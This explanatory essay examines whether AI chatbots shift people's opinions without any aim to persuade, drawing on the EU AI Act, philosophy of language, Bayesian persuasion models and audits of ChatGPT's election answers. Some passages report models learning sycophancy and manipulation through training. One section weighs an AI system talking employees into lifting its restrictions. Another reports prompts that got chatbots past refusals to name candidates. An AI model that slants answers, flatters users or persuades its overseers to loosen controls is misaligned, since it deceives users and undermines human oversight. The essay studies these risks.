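# Can an AI system influence people just by talking to them? The evidence on influence without persuasive design

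## What it means to influence by communication alone

Some people who use chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to look things up, draft text or get advice come away with a changed opinion that nobody set out to give them. For example, a student might ask a chatbot for a summary of a general strike in the 1920s. The summary is accurate, but it covers the strikers' wages at greater length than the food shortages that followed. The student, who had no strong view before, now thinks a little better of the strikers. Nobody at the company that built the chatbot wanted this, and the student never asked for an opinion. Researchers have tested a similar exchange in a controlled experiment.

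The student's change of mind is a case of influence, which covers any change in a person's beliefs, choices or behaviour that a conversation causes, whether or not anyone intended it. Persuasion is the narrower case in which the speaker, or whoever instructs the speaker, intends the change. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra, 2026) takes a similar definition from communication research, that persuasion is communication intended to shift beliefs, opinions or attitudes. But it also uses the word more loosely, applying "spontaneous persuasion" to persuasive techniques that appear in everyday conversations which don't call for them, as when a chatbot tells someone with depression that over 20 million American adults have had a major depressive episode. That statistic may well influence the person who reads it, but under the narrower definition it is persuasion only if someone,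 or conceivably the model itself, intends the change.

Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Many definitions add that it must be hidden. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) treats covertness as one way to tell manipulation from persuasion, since people generally know when someone is trying to persuade them. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (Franklin, Tomei and Gorman, 2023) accepts covertness as a good proxy but notes that guilt trips can be manipulative without being hidden. Covertness is also a poor test for the strike summary, because the student doesn't notice any attempt to change his mind, possibly because there was none.

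### Where an aim could lie

An aim to persuade could come from the developer, the operator, or the model's own learned behaviour. The developer is the company that trains the model, the program that produces the chatbot's text. The company could train the model to praise its products. The operator deploys the model and writes its prompt, the standing instructions that users usually never see. An operator such as a hotel chain might include a persuasion instruction, a line telling the model to change the user's mind.

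When a program's behaviour is learned, it isn't obvious what it means for the program to aim at anything. Carroll and colleagues distinguish incentive from intent. A model has an incentive to influence people if doing so increased its reward, the score that training pushes it to raise. It has intent if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. A model with an incentive may still lack intent, because it may never find the rewarded behaviour, or may find it by chance without doing it reliably. One test they discuss is to change the circumstances and see whether the model adapts to keep its influence. Other tests require knowing what the model expects its words to do, which is hard to determine in language models. They add that describing a system as having intent doesn't reduce its designers' responsibility. *Manipulation and the AI Act*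 (2025), a legal analysis, argues that a system can have an intention through its designer's intention, but that this becomes complicated once the system acts autonomously from its designer.

In experiments on an unmodified chatbot, meaning a model with no instruction to persuade or take a side, the researchers are the operator, so they have ruled out an operator's aim but not the other two.

### Two readings of "alone"

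"Communication alone" can mean talk without an aim to persuade, or talk without a lean, which is a systematic tilt towards one side in what a model says, selects or emphasises. Talk can easily meet either condition without the other. The strike summary may have no persuasive aim and still lean, if the model gives the strikers more favourable treatment every time. An operator who wants to reduce partisan hostility might instruct a chatbot to set out both sides at equal length, which would be persuasion with hardly any lean.

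Evidence for the first reading is easier to find. If people's views shift after they talk to a model that nobody told to persuade them, then influence doesn't need an instruction to persuade, but a lean in the model's answers could still explain the whole shift. The second reading is more demanding, and perhaps no conversation about a contested subject fully meets it. A 300-word summary of a strike, for example, has to leave out almost everything. A single summary can also favour one side by accident, which is a lean only if the same tilt recurs across many summaries.

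An AI's answer can also favor one side without being wrong. An accurate answer to whether vaccines cause autism, for example, should say that they don't. I think most researchers would concede that whether influence through accurate but one-sided facts counts as influence by communication alone is partly a question of definition. Experiments can still separate the effect of the facts from the effect of an instruction to persuade.

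### A ladder of conditions

The experiments differ mainly in what the researchers told the model to do, and one can arrange their conditions as a ladder.

| Condition | What the model does | Aim to persuade | Lean on the issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talk on an unrelated topic | Discusses something other than the issue under study | None on the issue | None, or close to it |
| Unmodified chatbot | Answers as it normally would | None from the operator | Trained-in, if any |
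| Model told only to inform | Supplies facts, with no instruction to change minds | None from the operator | Trained-in, or in the facts themselves |
| Assigned lean inside ordinary help | Favours one side while helping with a task such as drafting | Disputable | Yes, by design |
| Concealed persuasion | Tries to change the user's mind without showing it | Yes | Usually |
| Open persuasion | Argues for a side in plain view | Yes | Usually |

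A trained-in lean is one the model acquires during training, without any instruction. An assigned lean is one that experimenters instruct the model to take so that they can measure its effect. The table marks the aim in the assigned-lean condition as disputable because an instruction to favour one side is not quite an instruction to change anyone's mind, although the experimenters can guess which way opinions will shift.

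The order follows how much persuasive design goes in, and it doesn't imply that effects grow with each step. What can be informative is the gap between two conditions. Comparing an unmodified chatbot with talk on an unrelated topic gives the effect of discussing the issue at all. Comparing an assigned lean with an unmodified chatbot gives the effect of the added lean, provided the rest of the conversation stays the same. Wider jumps are harder to interpret. Poungpeth and colleagues, for instance, compare minimal instructions with a prompt to respond as persuasively as possible, and between those two the aim, the content and the style can all change together. (Their conversations are simulated, so they measure what models write and not what happens to readers.)

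### How a lean can arise without a plan

Developers make a chatbot in two broad stages. In pretraining, the model predicts each next word or fragment in an enormous body of text from what came before, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce its errors. In tuning, people compare or grade sample answers, and the procedure adjusts the numbers again to make the kind of answer they prefer more likely. Both stages can produce a slant that nobody chose. If the text contains more sympathetic accounts of strikers than hostile ones, or if the graders find sympathetic summaries better written, the model's summaries may favour strikers too. Tuning can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or flatter them, because people often rate agreement highly. Carroll and colleagues describe how both stages can lead to manipulation, since models imitate human text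 that contains manipulative behaviour and training on human feedback can reward it.

A trained-in lean can show up in which sources a model favors and how it edits text, as well as in the opinions it states. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) documents latent preferences for particular sources, which affect how models process information from those sources. The paper takes no position on whether such preferences are bad, and a preference for reliable sources could clearly help users. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) measures the bias that models introduce when they improve or draft people's social media posts, and compares it with the opinions that the same models express directly. This comparison matters because a model might decline to give its view on a subject and still slant a paragraph about it.

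### How experiments measure a change

Opinions change for many reasons, including the news and answering the same question twice. Experimenters deal with this by randomly assigning people either to talk to the chatbot or to join a control group, which does something else or nothing, so the groups differ only by chance at the start.

Suppose two groups of 1,000 people rate the statement "the strike was justified" from 0 to 100, and both average 49. One group then reads the chatbot's summary and the other serves as a control. Afterwards, the readers average 54 and the control group averages 50. The readers rose by 5 points, but 1 point of that would probably have happened anyway, so the estimated effect is 54 − 50 = 4 points.

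Researchers compare shifts measured on different scales by dividing each one by its standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely answers spread. If the SD is 20, a 4-point shift is 4 ÷ 20 = 0.2 SD. On a seven-point scale with an SD of 1.5, a shift of 0.3 points would also be 0.2 SD.

Effects on choices need a different unit, the percentage point. If 40% of the control group and 43% of the readers would sign a petition for a memorial to the strikers, the difference is 3 percentage points, even though 43 is 7.5% more than 40.

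The margin of error also depends on the number of participants. With 1,000 people in each group, the margin on the 4-point effect is roughly 1.8 points either way. With 100 in each, it is about 5.5, and the same result would be compatible with no effect. Studies that divide their participants among many versions of a conversation, known as arms, have fewer people in each comparison and therefore wider margins. *Just the facts*, an experiment on using conversations with GPT-4 to debunk conspiracy beliefs, had eight treatment arms and 1,297 participants. An average also doesn't show how the change was distributed. An average shift of 4 points could mean that everyone shifted by 4, or that one person in ten shifted by 40 and the rest did not change.

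### Why intent matters in law

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling, supplying or using an AI system that deploys subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" with "the objective, or the effect of materially distorting" people's behaviour. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the original proposal banned only intended distortion, and later changes extended the ban to cases where distortion is an effect but not the aim.

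An effect alone is not enough, however. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices (2025) break the provision into four conditions, all of which must hold:

- Someone places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system deploys a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour. It must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that they decide something they otherwise would not have.
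- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The word "purposefully" is hard to reconcile with "effect". Franklin and colleagues connect it with intent, which separates systems that manipulate by design or planning from those that do so incidentally. The Commission reads the ban as covering systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so", through either of the two routes above, manipulative training data and human feedback that rewards manipulation. So the ban can apply when the aim exists only in the model's learned behaviour. But incidental behaviour falls outside this category, as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures where significant harm is reasonably likely. Under the guidelines, the ban can apply to a well-being chatbot that pushes users into excessive exercise without rest or water, even if the provider did not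 intend this.

Recital 29, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, supports this reading on harm. A provider need not intend to cause significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice. The recital also makes allowance for distortion caused by outside factors that the provider could not reasonably foresee or control, and it does not treat ordinary lawful advertising as manipulative in itself. How courts will draw these lines is still open, because the European Commission stated on publishing the guidelines that they are non-binding and that authoritative interpretation belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

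The prohibition has applied since 2 February 2025 and, according to a European Commission report, its enforcement rules apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, adding two bans on sexual imagery to Article 5 but leaving point (a) unchanged. The prohibition does not cover the case of the student with the strike summary. His opinion moved only slightly, he took no harmful decision because of it, and the Commission interprets "material distortion" as a substantial impact on behaviour that goes beyond minor influence.

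## Why talk can change minds when nobody intends it to

Philosophers of language distinguish what a speaker is trying to do from the effects of the words. J. L. Austin's *How To Do Things with Words*, a set of lectures published in 1962, describes three acts that a person performs at once by speaking. Suppose a man says "Shoot her!" The locutionary act is saying those words with their ordinary meaning. The illocutionary act is what he does in saying them, such as urging, advising or ordering someone to shoot. If his words persuade the listener, producing that effect is the perlocutionary act.

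A speaker can argue or warn by saying "I argue that" or "I warn you that", but can't convince a listener just by saying "I convince you that". A warning succeeds once the audience hears it and takes it as a warning, whereas convincing depends on what the audience goes on to believe.

A speaker may therefore intend a perlocutionary effect that never occurs, or cause one that he didn't intend or even tried to avoid. Austin's example is a person who deters someone from a plan by telling him, "perhaps guilelessly yet opportunely", what its consequences would be. In a footnote he adds that giving people straightforward information almost always affects what they do. Lassiter (2014), in *When Words Do Things*, writes that perlocutions bring things about in the world "whether the speaker likes it or not". Such effects don't make a statement any less true. The accuracy of the strike summary is therefore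 a separate matter from its influence on the student, and on Austin's account that influence needs no special explanation.

H. P. Grice's *Meaning* (1957) uses intention to explain meaning rather than influence. Grice argues that a speaker means something by an utterance, roughly, if he intends it to produce an effect in an audience by getting them to recognise that intention. Intending to produce a belief isn't enough. If a man leaves someone else's handkerchief near a murder scene so that the detective will suspect its owner, the handkerchief doesn't mean that the owner did it. Grice also compares showing Mr. X a photograph of his wife being too familiar with Mr. Y with drawing him a picture of it. The photograph would inform Mr. X even if he found it in his room by accident, whereas the drawing would inform him only if he took it as an attempt to do so, and not as a doodle. Grice counts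 only the drawing as a case of meaning something.

It is unclear whether a chatbot's answer is more like the photograph or the drawing. If the chatbot has no intentions, then on Grice's account it means nothing by its sentences, and they would change beliefs as the photograph does, as evidence that the reader interprets for himself. But people probably take the answer as somebody telling them something, as Mr. X takes the drawing. If so, their trust may rest on an intention to inform that isn't there. Grice's remark on traffic lights suggests a middle position. A red light means that traffic must stop, and although it would be unnatural to say that anybody in particular meant this by the light, he thinks there is still some sort of reference to somebody's intentions.

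Grice also leaves a speaker's further aims out of the meaning. If someone gives a man information to get him to do something, the intended action is not part of what the words mean. The same true sentence can therefore come from a speaker with or without such an aim, and a reader can't tell which from the sentence alone. One objection in Open University teaching material is that many meaningful utterances are made without any intention to make an audience believe something. This counts against Grice's theory of meaning, but it is consistent with the idea that words can influence people without such an intention.

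### How a selection of true facts can mislead

Neither philosopher estimates how large an unintended effect might be, but a small calculation gives some idea. Suppose ten equally strong facts bear on a claim, such as that a strike helped the workers who took part. Each of the five facts in favour doubles the odds that the claim is true, and each of the five against halves them. Odds compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false, so 50% is odds of 1 to 1 and 80% is odds of 4 to 1. Together, the ten facts leave the odds unchanged, because the five doublings and five halvings cancel out.

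Now suppose a model writes a short summary that reports three facts for the claim and one against. A reader who starts at 50% and treats these as a fair sample multiplies the odds accordingly:

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 4

Odds of 4 to 1 correspond to a belief of 80%. Every statement was true, and the reader's arithmetic was correct. A reader who knows that the full set is balanced stays at 50%, because she can work out that two of the six missing facts are for the claim and four are against it.

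Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the tilt comes from an instruction, from training or from chance. Chance alone would produce it quite often. If a model picked four of the ten facts blindly, these would be the possible results:

| Facts reported (for, against) | How often | Belief of a reader who started at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 4, 0 | 2.4% | 94% |
| 3, 1 | 23.8% | 80% |
| 2, 2 | 47.6% | 50% |
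| 1, 3 | 23.8% | 20% |
| 0, 4 | 2.4% | 6% |

Just over half of the readers would change their minds, most of them by 30 points, but the average belief would still be 50% because the shifts cancel. An experiment that compared only group averages would find no effect. If the model leaned one way and gave everyone the same three facts for and one against, every reader would move to 80%. A conversation can therefore influence one person without any lean, but when the evidence is balanced it takes a lean to push many people the same way. When the evidence is not balanced, as with vaccines and autism, even a fair summary will move people in one direction. The choice of facts can also follow each user's existing opinion, as in formal models of agreeable chatbots.

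Economists have long studied speakers who can withhold information but not lie, an approach that *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces to work by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. A listener who knows what such a speaker wants can suspect that anything the speaker left out would have hurt his case. Someone using a chatbot that has no apparent stake in the subject lacks this clue, and might reasonably assume that its omissions are random.

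### What a perfectly rational listener allows

The reader who moved to 80% went wrong by not considering how the model selected its facts. But talk can change what people do even when they overlook nothing. Kamenica's (2019) review of the economic research defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information. It assumes that listeners understand where the information comes from and respond to it rationally. This definition is broader than the one that requires an aim, although the speakers in the economic models do have one.

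*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the standard example. A prosecutor wants a judge to convict a defendant, and both think there is a 30% chance that he is guilty. The judge convicts if she thinks guilt is at least 50% likely. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, including which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but must by law report the full outcome. The judge would always acquit without an investigation, and would convict 30% of the time after a perfect one.

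The best investigation for the prosecutor always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but also does so for three in every seven innocent defendants. Out of 100 defendants, 30 are guilty and 70 are innocent, so it points to guilt for all 30 of the guilty and 30 of the innocent. The judge knows that a result pointing to guilt is right half the time, which is just enough for her to convict. She convicts those 60 defendants and acquits the other 40, who she knows are innocent.

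The judge's belief that the defendant is guilty is 50% in 60 cases and 0% in the other 40, so it averages 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, exactly where it started. But the conviction rate has risen from zero to 60%. The judge reasons correctly throughout, and she knows that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. The investigation doesn't help her, since she decides 70 of the 100 cases correctly, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

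This works because the judge acts on a threshold. Lowering her belief that the defendant is guilty from 30% to 0% doesn't hurt the prosecutor, because she was going to acquit anyway, while raising it to 50% wins him a conviction. If she instead set a fine in proportion to her belief, the rises and falls would cancel, and a prosecutor who wanted high fines would gain nothing on average. Voting or signing a petition is a yes-or-no decision like the verdict, while rating a statement from 0 to 100 is more like setting the fine.

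*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* gives the general rule that, before a rational person hears new evidence, her expectation of her own later belief equals her present belief. But if 1,000 people all start at 50% on something true and then read good evidence for it, their average belief should rise, and an experimenter who had already seen the evidence could have predicted this. So a shift in a group's average opinion doesn't by itself show that people were irrational or that anyone manipulated them.

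Unlike an unmodified chatbot, the prosecutor designs his signal, but the judge's response doesn't depend on his having done so. If a crime laboratory's test happened to wrongly implicate three in seven innocent people, she would convict the same 60 defendants. Design lets the prosecutor fit the error rate to her threshold, whereas information that nobody designed could have the maximum effect only by luck. A test that wrongly implicated four in seven would leave her only 43% sure after a positive result, and she would convict nobody. One that wrongly implicated two in seven would lead to 50 convictions.

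The prosecutor must also commit to reporting results he dislikes. Kamenica and Gentzkow compare this to a school that fixes a coarse grading policy in advance, or to researchers who must register a clinical trial before they enrol anyone. Training similarly shapes how a chatbot will answer before a question arrives, but the user doesn't know the resulting rule the way the judge knows the investigation. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that no other form of communication would gain the prosecutor more, so 60% is the most he can achieve with a rational judge, but that limit doesn't apply to someone who misunderstands how a speaker chose the facts.

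### Why listeners discount a speaker with something to gain

A speaker who cannot commit himself in this way has a harder time being believed. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed cheap talk, in which a better-informed sender can say anything without penalty and a receiver then acts in a way that affects them both. If their interests differ, the sender can't credibly report exactly what he knows. He can at best indicate a range in which the truth lies, and he can be more informative the closer their interests are. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof of the main theorem, which still holds.

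*Modeling Strategic Communication* (Crawford, 2017) describes a simple version that Wang and colleagues ran in the laboratory. The sender sees a number from 1 to 5 and sends a message from 1 to 5, and the receiver then picks a number. The receiver does best by matching the true number. The sender does best if the receiver picks the true number plus a bias. The bias is 0, 1 or 2, depending on the version of the game, and both players know it.

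- With a bias of 0, the sender can tell the truth and the receiver can believe it.
- With a bias of 1, the most the sender can credibly convey is whether the number is 1 or something higher. On hearing that it is higher, the receiver picks 3 or 4.
- With a bias of 2, the messages carry no information, so the receiver ignores them and picks 3.

Participants playing biased senders exaggerated, but they told the truth more often than the theory predicts. Receivers trusted them more than the theory predicts and more than was wise, so the numbers they picked were usually too high on average. As the theory predicts, communication was more informative when the players' interests were closer.

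Crawford points out that the theory rules out systematic deception only because the receiver knows the sender's preferences. Suppose the sender has a bias of 1 but the receiver thinks it is 0. The sender adds 1 to every number, up to the maximum of 5, and the receiver believes him. The true numbers average 3, but her picks (2, 3, 4, 5 and 5) average 3.8. If she had known about the bias, she would have picked 1 when the number was 1 and either 3 or 4 otherwise. Those picks also average 3 if she chooses evenly between 3 and 4, so a known bias leaves her less well informed but doesn't change her average pick. A bias that an AI system acquired in training could raise her picks in the same way as the unknown bias, even if nobody, human or machine, wanted her to pick a higher number.

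### Epistemic vigilance

People have to judge a speaker's interests from incomplete evidence. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) claim in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have mental mechanisms for guarding against accidental and intentional misinformation. They think the major problem is other people's interests and honesty rather than their competence, since others are mistaken no more often than we are. A listener wants true and relevant information, but a speaker wants to produce some effect, and the message that does so best may be false.

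"Epistemic Vigilance" compares vigilance to walking through a crowd. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, but they also keep track of where others are heading, mostly without noticing, and pay closer attention when someone seems aggressive or distracted. On this view, vigilance makes a great deal of trust possible.

Some evidence suggests that people are less careful than this. Daniel Gilbert and colleagues showed participants statements about supposed Hopi words, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. Participants who were distracted during the signal tended to remember false statements as true, as if people first accept what they read and then check it. Sperber and colleagues reply that participants had no reason to spend effort on these statements, because nothing followed from one being false. When Hasson and colleagues ran a similar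 experiment in 2005 with statements that would matter if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. If this is right, people are least guarded about matters they don't care about, as may have been the case with the student and his strike.

Hugo Mercier, one of the article's authors, has since developed it into a book in which he argues that people are not gullible. He argues that they weigh a claim against what they already believe and consider whether its source is competent and well-meaning, and that most attempts at mass persuasion fail. There are apparent exceptions. Cognition and Culture's *Epistemic vigilance… and epistemic recklessness* discusses a group of believers who do not welcome dissenters, and raises the question of how people shift from their usual vigilance to something closer to recklessness.

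### Whether a disinterested machine gets past these defences

An apparently disinterested machine probably gets past some of these defences and not others. A listener who asks what the speaker stands to gain will find no obvious answer when a chatbot summarises a strike from the 1920s, and if Sperber and colleagues are right, vigilance mainly guards against speakers who have something to gain. People can also check a claim against their own beliefs, whoever made it, so this check should protect them just as well from a machine, at least on subjects they know. However, it offers little protection against selective use of facts. Each of the four facts in the summary would pass the check, and the user would have to wonder what was missing. She can at least ask the chatbot for the other side, which is harder to do with a newspaper, although the same model then selects what to include.

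Suspicion about motives may also matter less than the theory suggests. Participants in the number game knew about the sender's bias and still believed too much of what the sender told them. Experimenters have found that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive aim did not weaken its effect, which is hard to explain if people protect themselves mainly by spotting motives. And users may not think of chatbots as disinterested, given that companies sell them. If people protect themselves mainly by checking claims against their prior beliefs, then unintended influence should be greatest on unfamiliar subjects and smallest on questions where people have held a view for years, whatever they think of the chatbot.

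### The stronger claim about a text channel

Some writing on AI safety makes the much stronger claim that a sufficiently capable AI system could get people to act on its behalf using only text. The models above don't establish this. The probability that information leads a rational listener to act is at most her starting belief divided by the belief at which she would act. For the judge, that limit is 30% ÷ 50% = 60%. If an employee thinks there is a 1% chance that it would be right to lift the restrictions on an AI system, and would need to be 90% sure before doing it, information alone could lead her to do it at most about 1.1% of the time. This isn't entirely reassuring, because a system that talked to thousands of employees might need only one of them to lift the restrictions.

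To do better than this, the system would need listeners who misjudge its interests or how it selects facts. It would also need an aim, which unintended influence lacks by definition, and enough knowledge of each person to work out what would change their mind. That last requirement is hard to meet. One contributor to *Bayesian persuasion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong that connects Kamenica and Gentzkow's model to worries about persuasive AI, expects that defining the set of possible states of the world would be practically impossible in most cases.

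The system could also use the channel for something other than information. Kamenica lists two other ways to influence behaviour, changing people's incentives and making an action easier for them, and the prosecutor's model excludes payments. But a text channel can carry an offer of money, a threat or working instructions. An AI system that got someone to act by paying him would confirm the stronger claim, but it wouldn't show that talk had changed any of his beliefs except about what he would be paid.

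## What chatbots say when nobody asks them to persuade

Researchers audit chatbots by sending them questions and rating the answers. Some audits count persuasive techniques, such as appeals to evidence or emotion, and others check whether the answers favor one side. Neither kind measures whether readers change their minds.

### Counting persuasive techniques

Poungpeth and colleagues counted the persuasive techniques that chatbots used in simulated conversations. They took the ten most upvoted posts from each of four Reddit forums, on mental health, marketing, politics and simple explanations of difficult things. They turned each post into a one-sentence question, such as why so many people now have trouble with gluten when humans have eaten bread for thousands of years. A language model played the user in one of 15 styles, such as arguing or venting, and the chatbot was GPT-5, Claude Sonnet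 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3 or Qwen3. In half of the conversations, the researchers prompted the chatbot only to write the next response an AI would make. In the other half, they prompted it to be persuasive and convince the user that its answer was correct. The 40 questions, 15 styles, five models and two prompts gave 6,000 conversations.

Gemini 2.5 Flash also labelled the replies, choosing up to three techniques for each from a list of 40. It found at least one technique in 7,654 of the 7,657 replies that the chatbots wrote without an instruction to persuade. It also found at least one in 63.4% of 372 of the most upvoted human comments on the original posts. Logical appeal was the most common technique in the chatbots' replies, appearing in 68.9% of them, compared with 22.6% of the human comments. People relied on negative emotions and the testimony of non-experts more than the chatbots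 did, and only people made threats.

The table compares three techniques. Some of the shares are calculated from the differences that Poungpeth and colleagues report. Framing means presenting facts in a particular light. Reflective thinking means getting the user to think something through, as when a chatbot asks a smoker why he is considering quitting now.

| Technique | Chatbots with no persuasion instruction | Chatbots told to persuade | Reddit comments |
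|---|---|---|---|
| Logical appeal | 69% | 77% | 23% |
| Framing | 34% | 53% | 5% |
| Reflective thinking | 21% | 4% | 3% |

When told to persuade, the models used logical appeal and framing more and almost stopped asking users to reflect. Poungpeth and colleagues conclude that earlier research on deliberately persuasive models bears little resemblance to everyday conversation. That seems too strong, since logical appeal was the most common technique and framing the second most common under both prompts.

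The subject of the conversation affected the replies more than the user's style did. Encouragement appeared in 53.1% of replies about mental health but 19.6% of replies overall. Among the models, Qwen3 used more affirmation and positive emotion, while Claude Sonnet 4 used more logic and evidence. Poungpeth and colleagues take this as a sign that such patterns come from developers' training choices and are not inevitable in a language model.

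### Whether giving a reason is persuasion

The figure of 7,654 out of 7,657 depends on a very broad idea of persuasion. In one example from the annotator's instructions, a chatbot explains that nicotine patches deliver a lower dose without the harmful chemicals in cigarettes, and so reduce cravings. The instructions label this a logical appeal because the chatbot explains the reasoning step by step. By that standard, almost anyone who answers a question helpfully is using a persuasive technique, so the result is mostly evidence that chatbots give reasons. Poungpeth and colleagues caution that finding a technique in a message doesn't mean the message persuades.

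The annotator was also better at detecting that some technique was present than at identifying which one. To check its labels, two experts labelled 53 chatbot replies. The annotator's accuracy was 98.1%, which matches 52 of the 53 replies and presumably means that at least one of its labels was right in each of those. Its precision was only 58.3%, so neither expert had probably chosen roughly four in ten of its labels. On a similar test with Reddit comments, its accuracy was 73.3%. The researchers also used different settings for the comments, so some of the gap between chatbots and people may come from the annotation. Some may also come from the setting, because the comments were replies to a post on a public forum, where jokes can get many upvotes.

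Counting persuasive techniques also can't show whether an answer favors one side. An answer that gives three reasons on each side of a question could receive the same labels as one that gives six reasons on one side, but the two would probably leave a reader with different opinions.

### ChatGPT's answers before the 2026 midterms

Some audits, including one of 18 models, look for a political lean by asking models to choose a candidate. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* reports one such test by the design studio Convovo, covering nearly 500 races in the 2026 US midterm elections. The researchers used the interface meant for software developers and told the models to name one candidate without hedging. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol picked Democrats in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 picked Republicans in 92%. The consumer versions of ChatGPT and Grok declined to answer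 the same question until the researchers found simple prompts that got around the refusal.

Developers also have policies for election questions. *AI Election Policy* (Prem and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants its models to focus on factual accuracy and avoid political bias, while Anthropic trains Claude not to volunteer political opinions. The paper did not test how well these policies work.

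Researchers at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) audited ChatGPT as people use it. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, they recruited 160 users in five states with competitive Senate races. Each participant installed a browser extension that used their own ChatGPT account to send a fixed set of questions about the candidates' positions, the current administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

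The extension sent every question four times, twice with ChatGPT's memory on, which lets it draw on a user's past conversations, and twice with it off. ChatGPT words its answer differently each time, so the researchers needed the repeats to measure how much two answers differ when the setting stays the same. They asked participants about their politics but never passed the answers on to ChatGPT, though it may have inferred some of them from the past conversations. Two AI judges, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated each of ChatGPT's answers from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without knowing which ones had used memory.

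With memory on, the answers moved 0.10 SD towards the participant's own party. The shift was 0.11 SD for Democrats and 0.08 SD for Republicans, although the Republican result was not statistically clear on its own. These are standard deviations of the judges' ratings, so they can't be compared with a shift of 0.10 SD in people's opinions. On the seven-point scale, the movement was less than a tenth of a point. With memory, 19% of answers were at least a point closer to the participant's party and 14% were at least a point further away. The remaining two-thirds or so moved by less than a point.

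When asked for voting advice, ChatGPT almost never told the user how to vote. The judges found an outright recommendation in 2 of 576 answers, both with its memory feature on.

### How a lean can lie in emphasis

The CITP researchers found that the websites ChatGPT cited leaned no further left or right with memory on. Using a program that measures tone, they also found that memory did not change how favourably ChatGPT described each candidate. They concluded that the difference seems to lie in what the answers emphasise.

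Suppose a voter asks where two Senate candidates stand on childcare. One answer gives each candidate's plan 100 words. Another gives the Democrat's plan 150 words, including what it would save a typical family, and the Republican's plan 50. Both answers could cite the same election guide, use neutral language and contain no errors. The second still gives the reader more reasons to favour the Democrat, just as three facts for a claim and one against can sway a reader who takes them for a fair sample.

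Researchers can check one part of emphasis, the order of the candidates, without a judge. Turning memory on reduced the share of answers that named the Republican first from 56% to 48% for Democratic users. For Republican users, the share fell from 59% to 56%. That change was too small to be statistically clear, and a pull towards their own party would have raised the share.

A chatbot's answer may also be uneven because more information is available about one candidate than another. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes a West Virginia voter who asked about immigration. ChatGPT listed several of Senator Shelley Moore Capito's positions and told him that less detailed material was publicly available from her opponent. ChatGPT may also tailor answers to a user's interests. Someone who has often asked it about health insurance may get more about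 health insurance, which could favour one party even if ChatGPT hasn't taken the user's politics into account. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot might select information that reinforces a voter's existing leanings, leaving the voter more confident but not necessarily better informed.

### After the vote

CITP repeated the audit with 167 users between 11 and 14 November, about a week after the election. Memory moved answers 0.08 SD towards the user's party. If memory made no difference, a shift at least this large would occur by chance about 7% of the time (p = .07), and researchers usually want this figure to be below 5%. The second estimate is close to the first, so it gives little reason to doubt that result, but it doesn't firmly confirm it. The researchers describe both sets of results as preliminary and say the numbers may change as they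 refine the methods and data.

ChatGPT recommended a candidate more often after the election, in 34 of 616 answers (5.5%). Memory made no difference to the number, with 17 recommendations in each setting. Most of the 34 recommendations favoured Democrats. When a participant in Texas asked about corporate corruption, ChatGPT named the Democrat, James Talarico, as the closest match, then gave a table of only his positions.

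It isn't clear what caused the increase. After the vote, the researchers changed their questions to ask whom the participant should have voted for, and a rule against giving voting advice might not cover an election that is over. ChatGPT's sources had also changed. Before the vote, 78% of its answers to requests for voting advice cited Democracy Works, a nonprofit that supplies official voting information, and afterwards none did. The researchers can't show that the change in sources caused the increase.

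The low number before the election may also be partly due to the fixed questions, which mentioned at most one priority, such as the cost of living. Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*, an Arabic-language news report, describes a Yale University study from October 2026 in which about 2,500 people talked to chatbots about the election in their own words. Once users had shared their political views, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79% of conversations and Claude in 40%. When people asked for a choice without giving their views, only Grok recommended candidates with any regularity, in 14% of those conversations. The Yale researchers did not measure whether the recommendations were accurate or biased, and a recommendation based on what a user has said does not necessarily mean the chatbot favors that candidate.

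The memory effect is also small compared with the average slant of some answers. On a set of news questions that CITP asked in both audits, the judges rated the average answer 0.93 points towards the Democratic side before the election and 0.92 points after it. This slant could come from ChatGPT's training, but the judges are also language models and may be slanted themselves. An accurate answer to a question about an administration's record can also favour one party. The comparison between memory on and memory off is more reliable, because a judge that rates every answer half a point too far to one side does so in both settings, and the error cancels out.

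### Whether text predicts a change of mind

Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether signs of manipulation in a conversation predict how far the user's beliefs move. They had 1,035 people in the US and UK discuss an everyday question with GPT-4o for five to ten turns. Some participants got a version with a hidden aim, harmful or benign, and others got one without. Everyone rated a related statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. For example, participants who told the chatbot they were lonely rated the statement that AI can provide emotional or mental health support.

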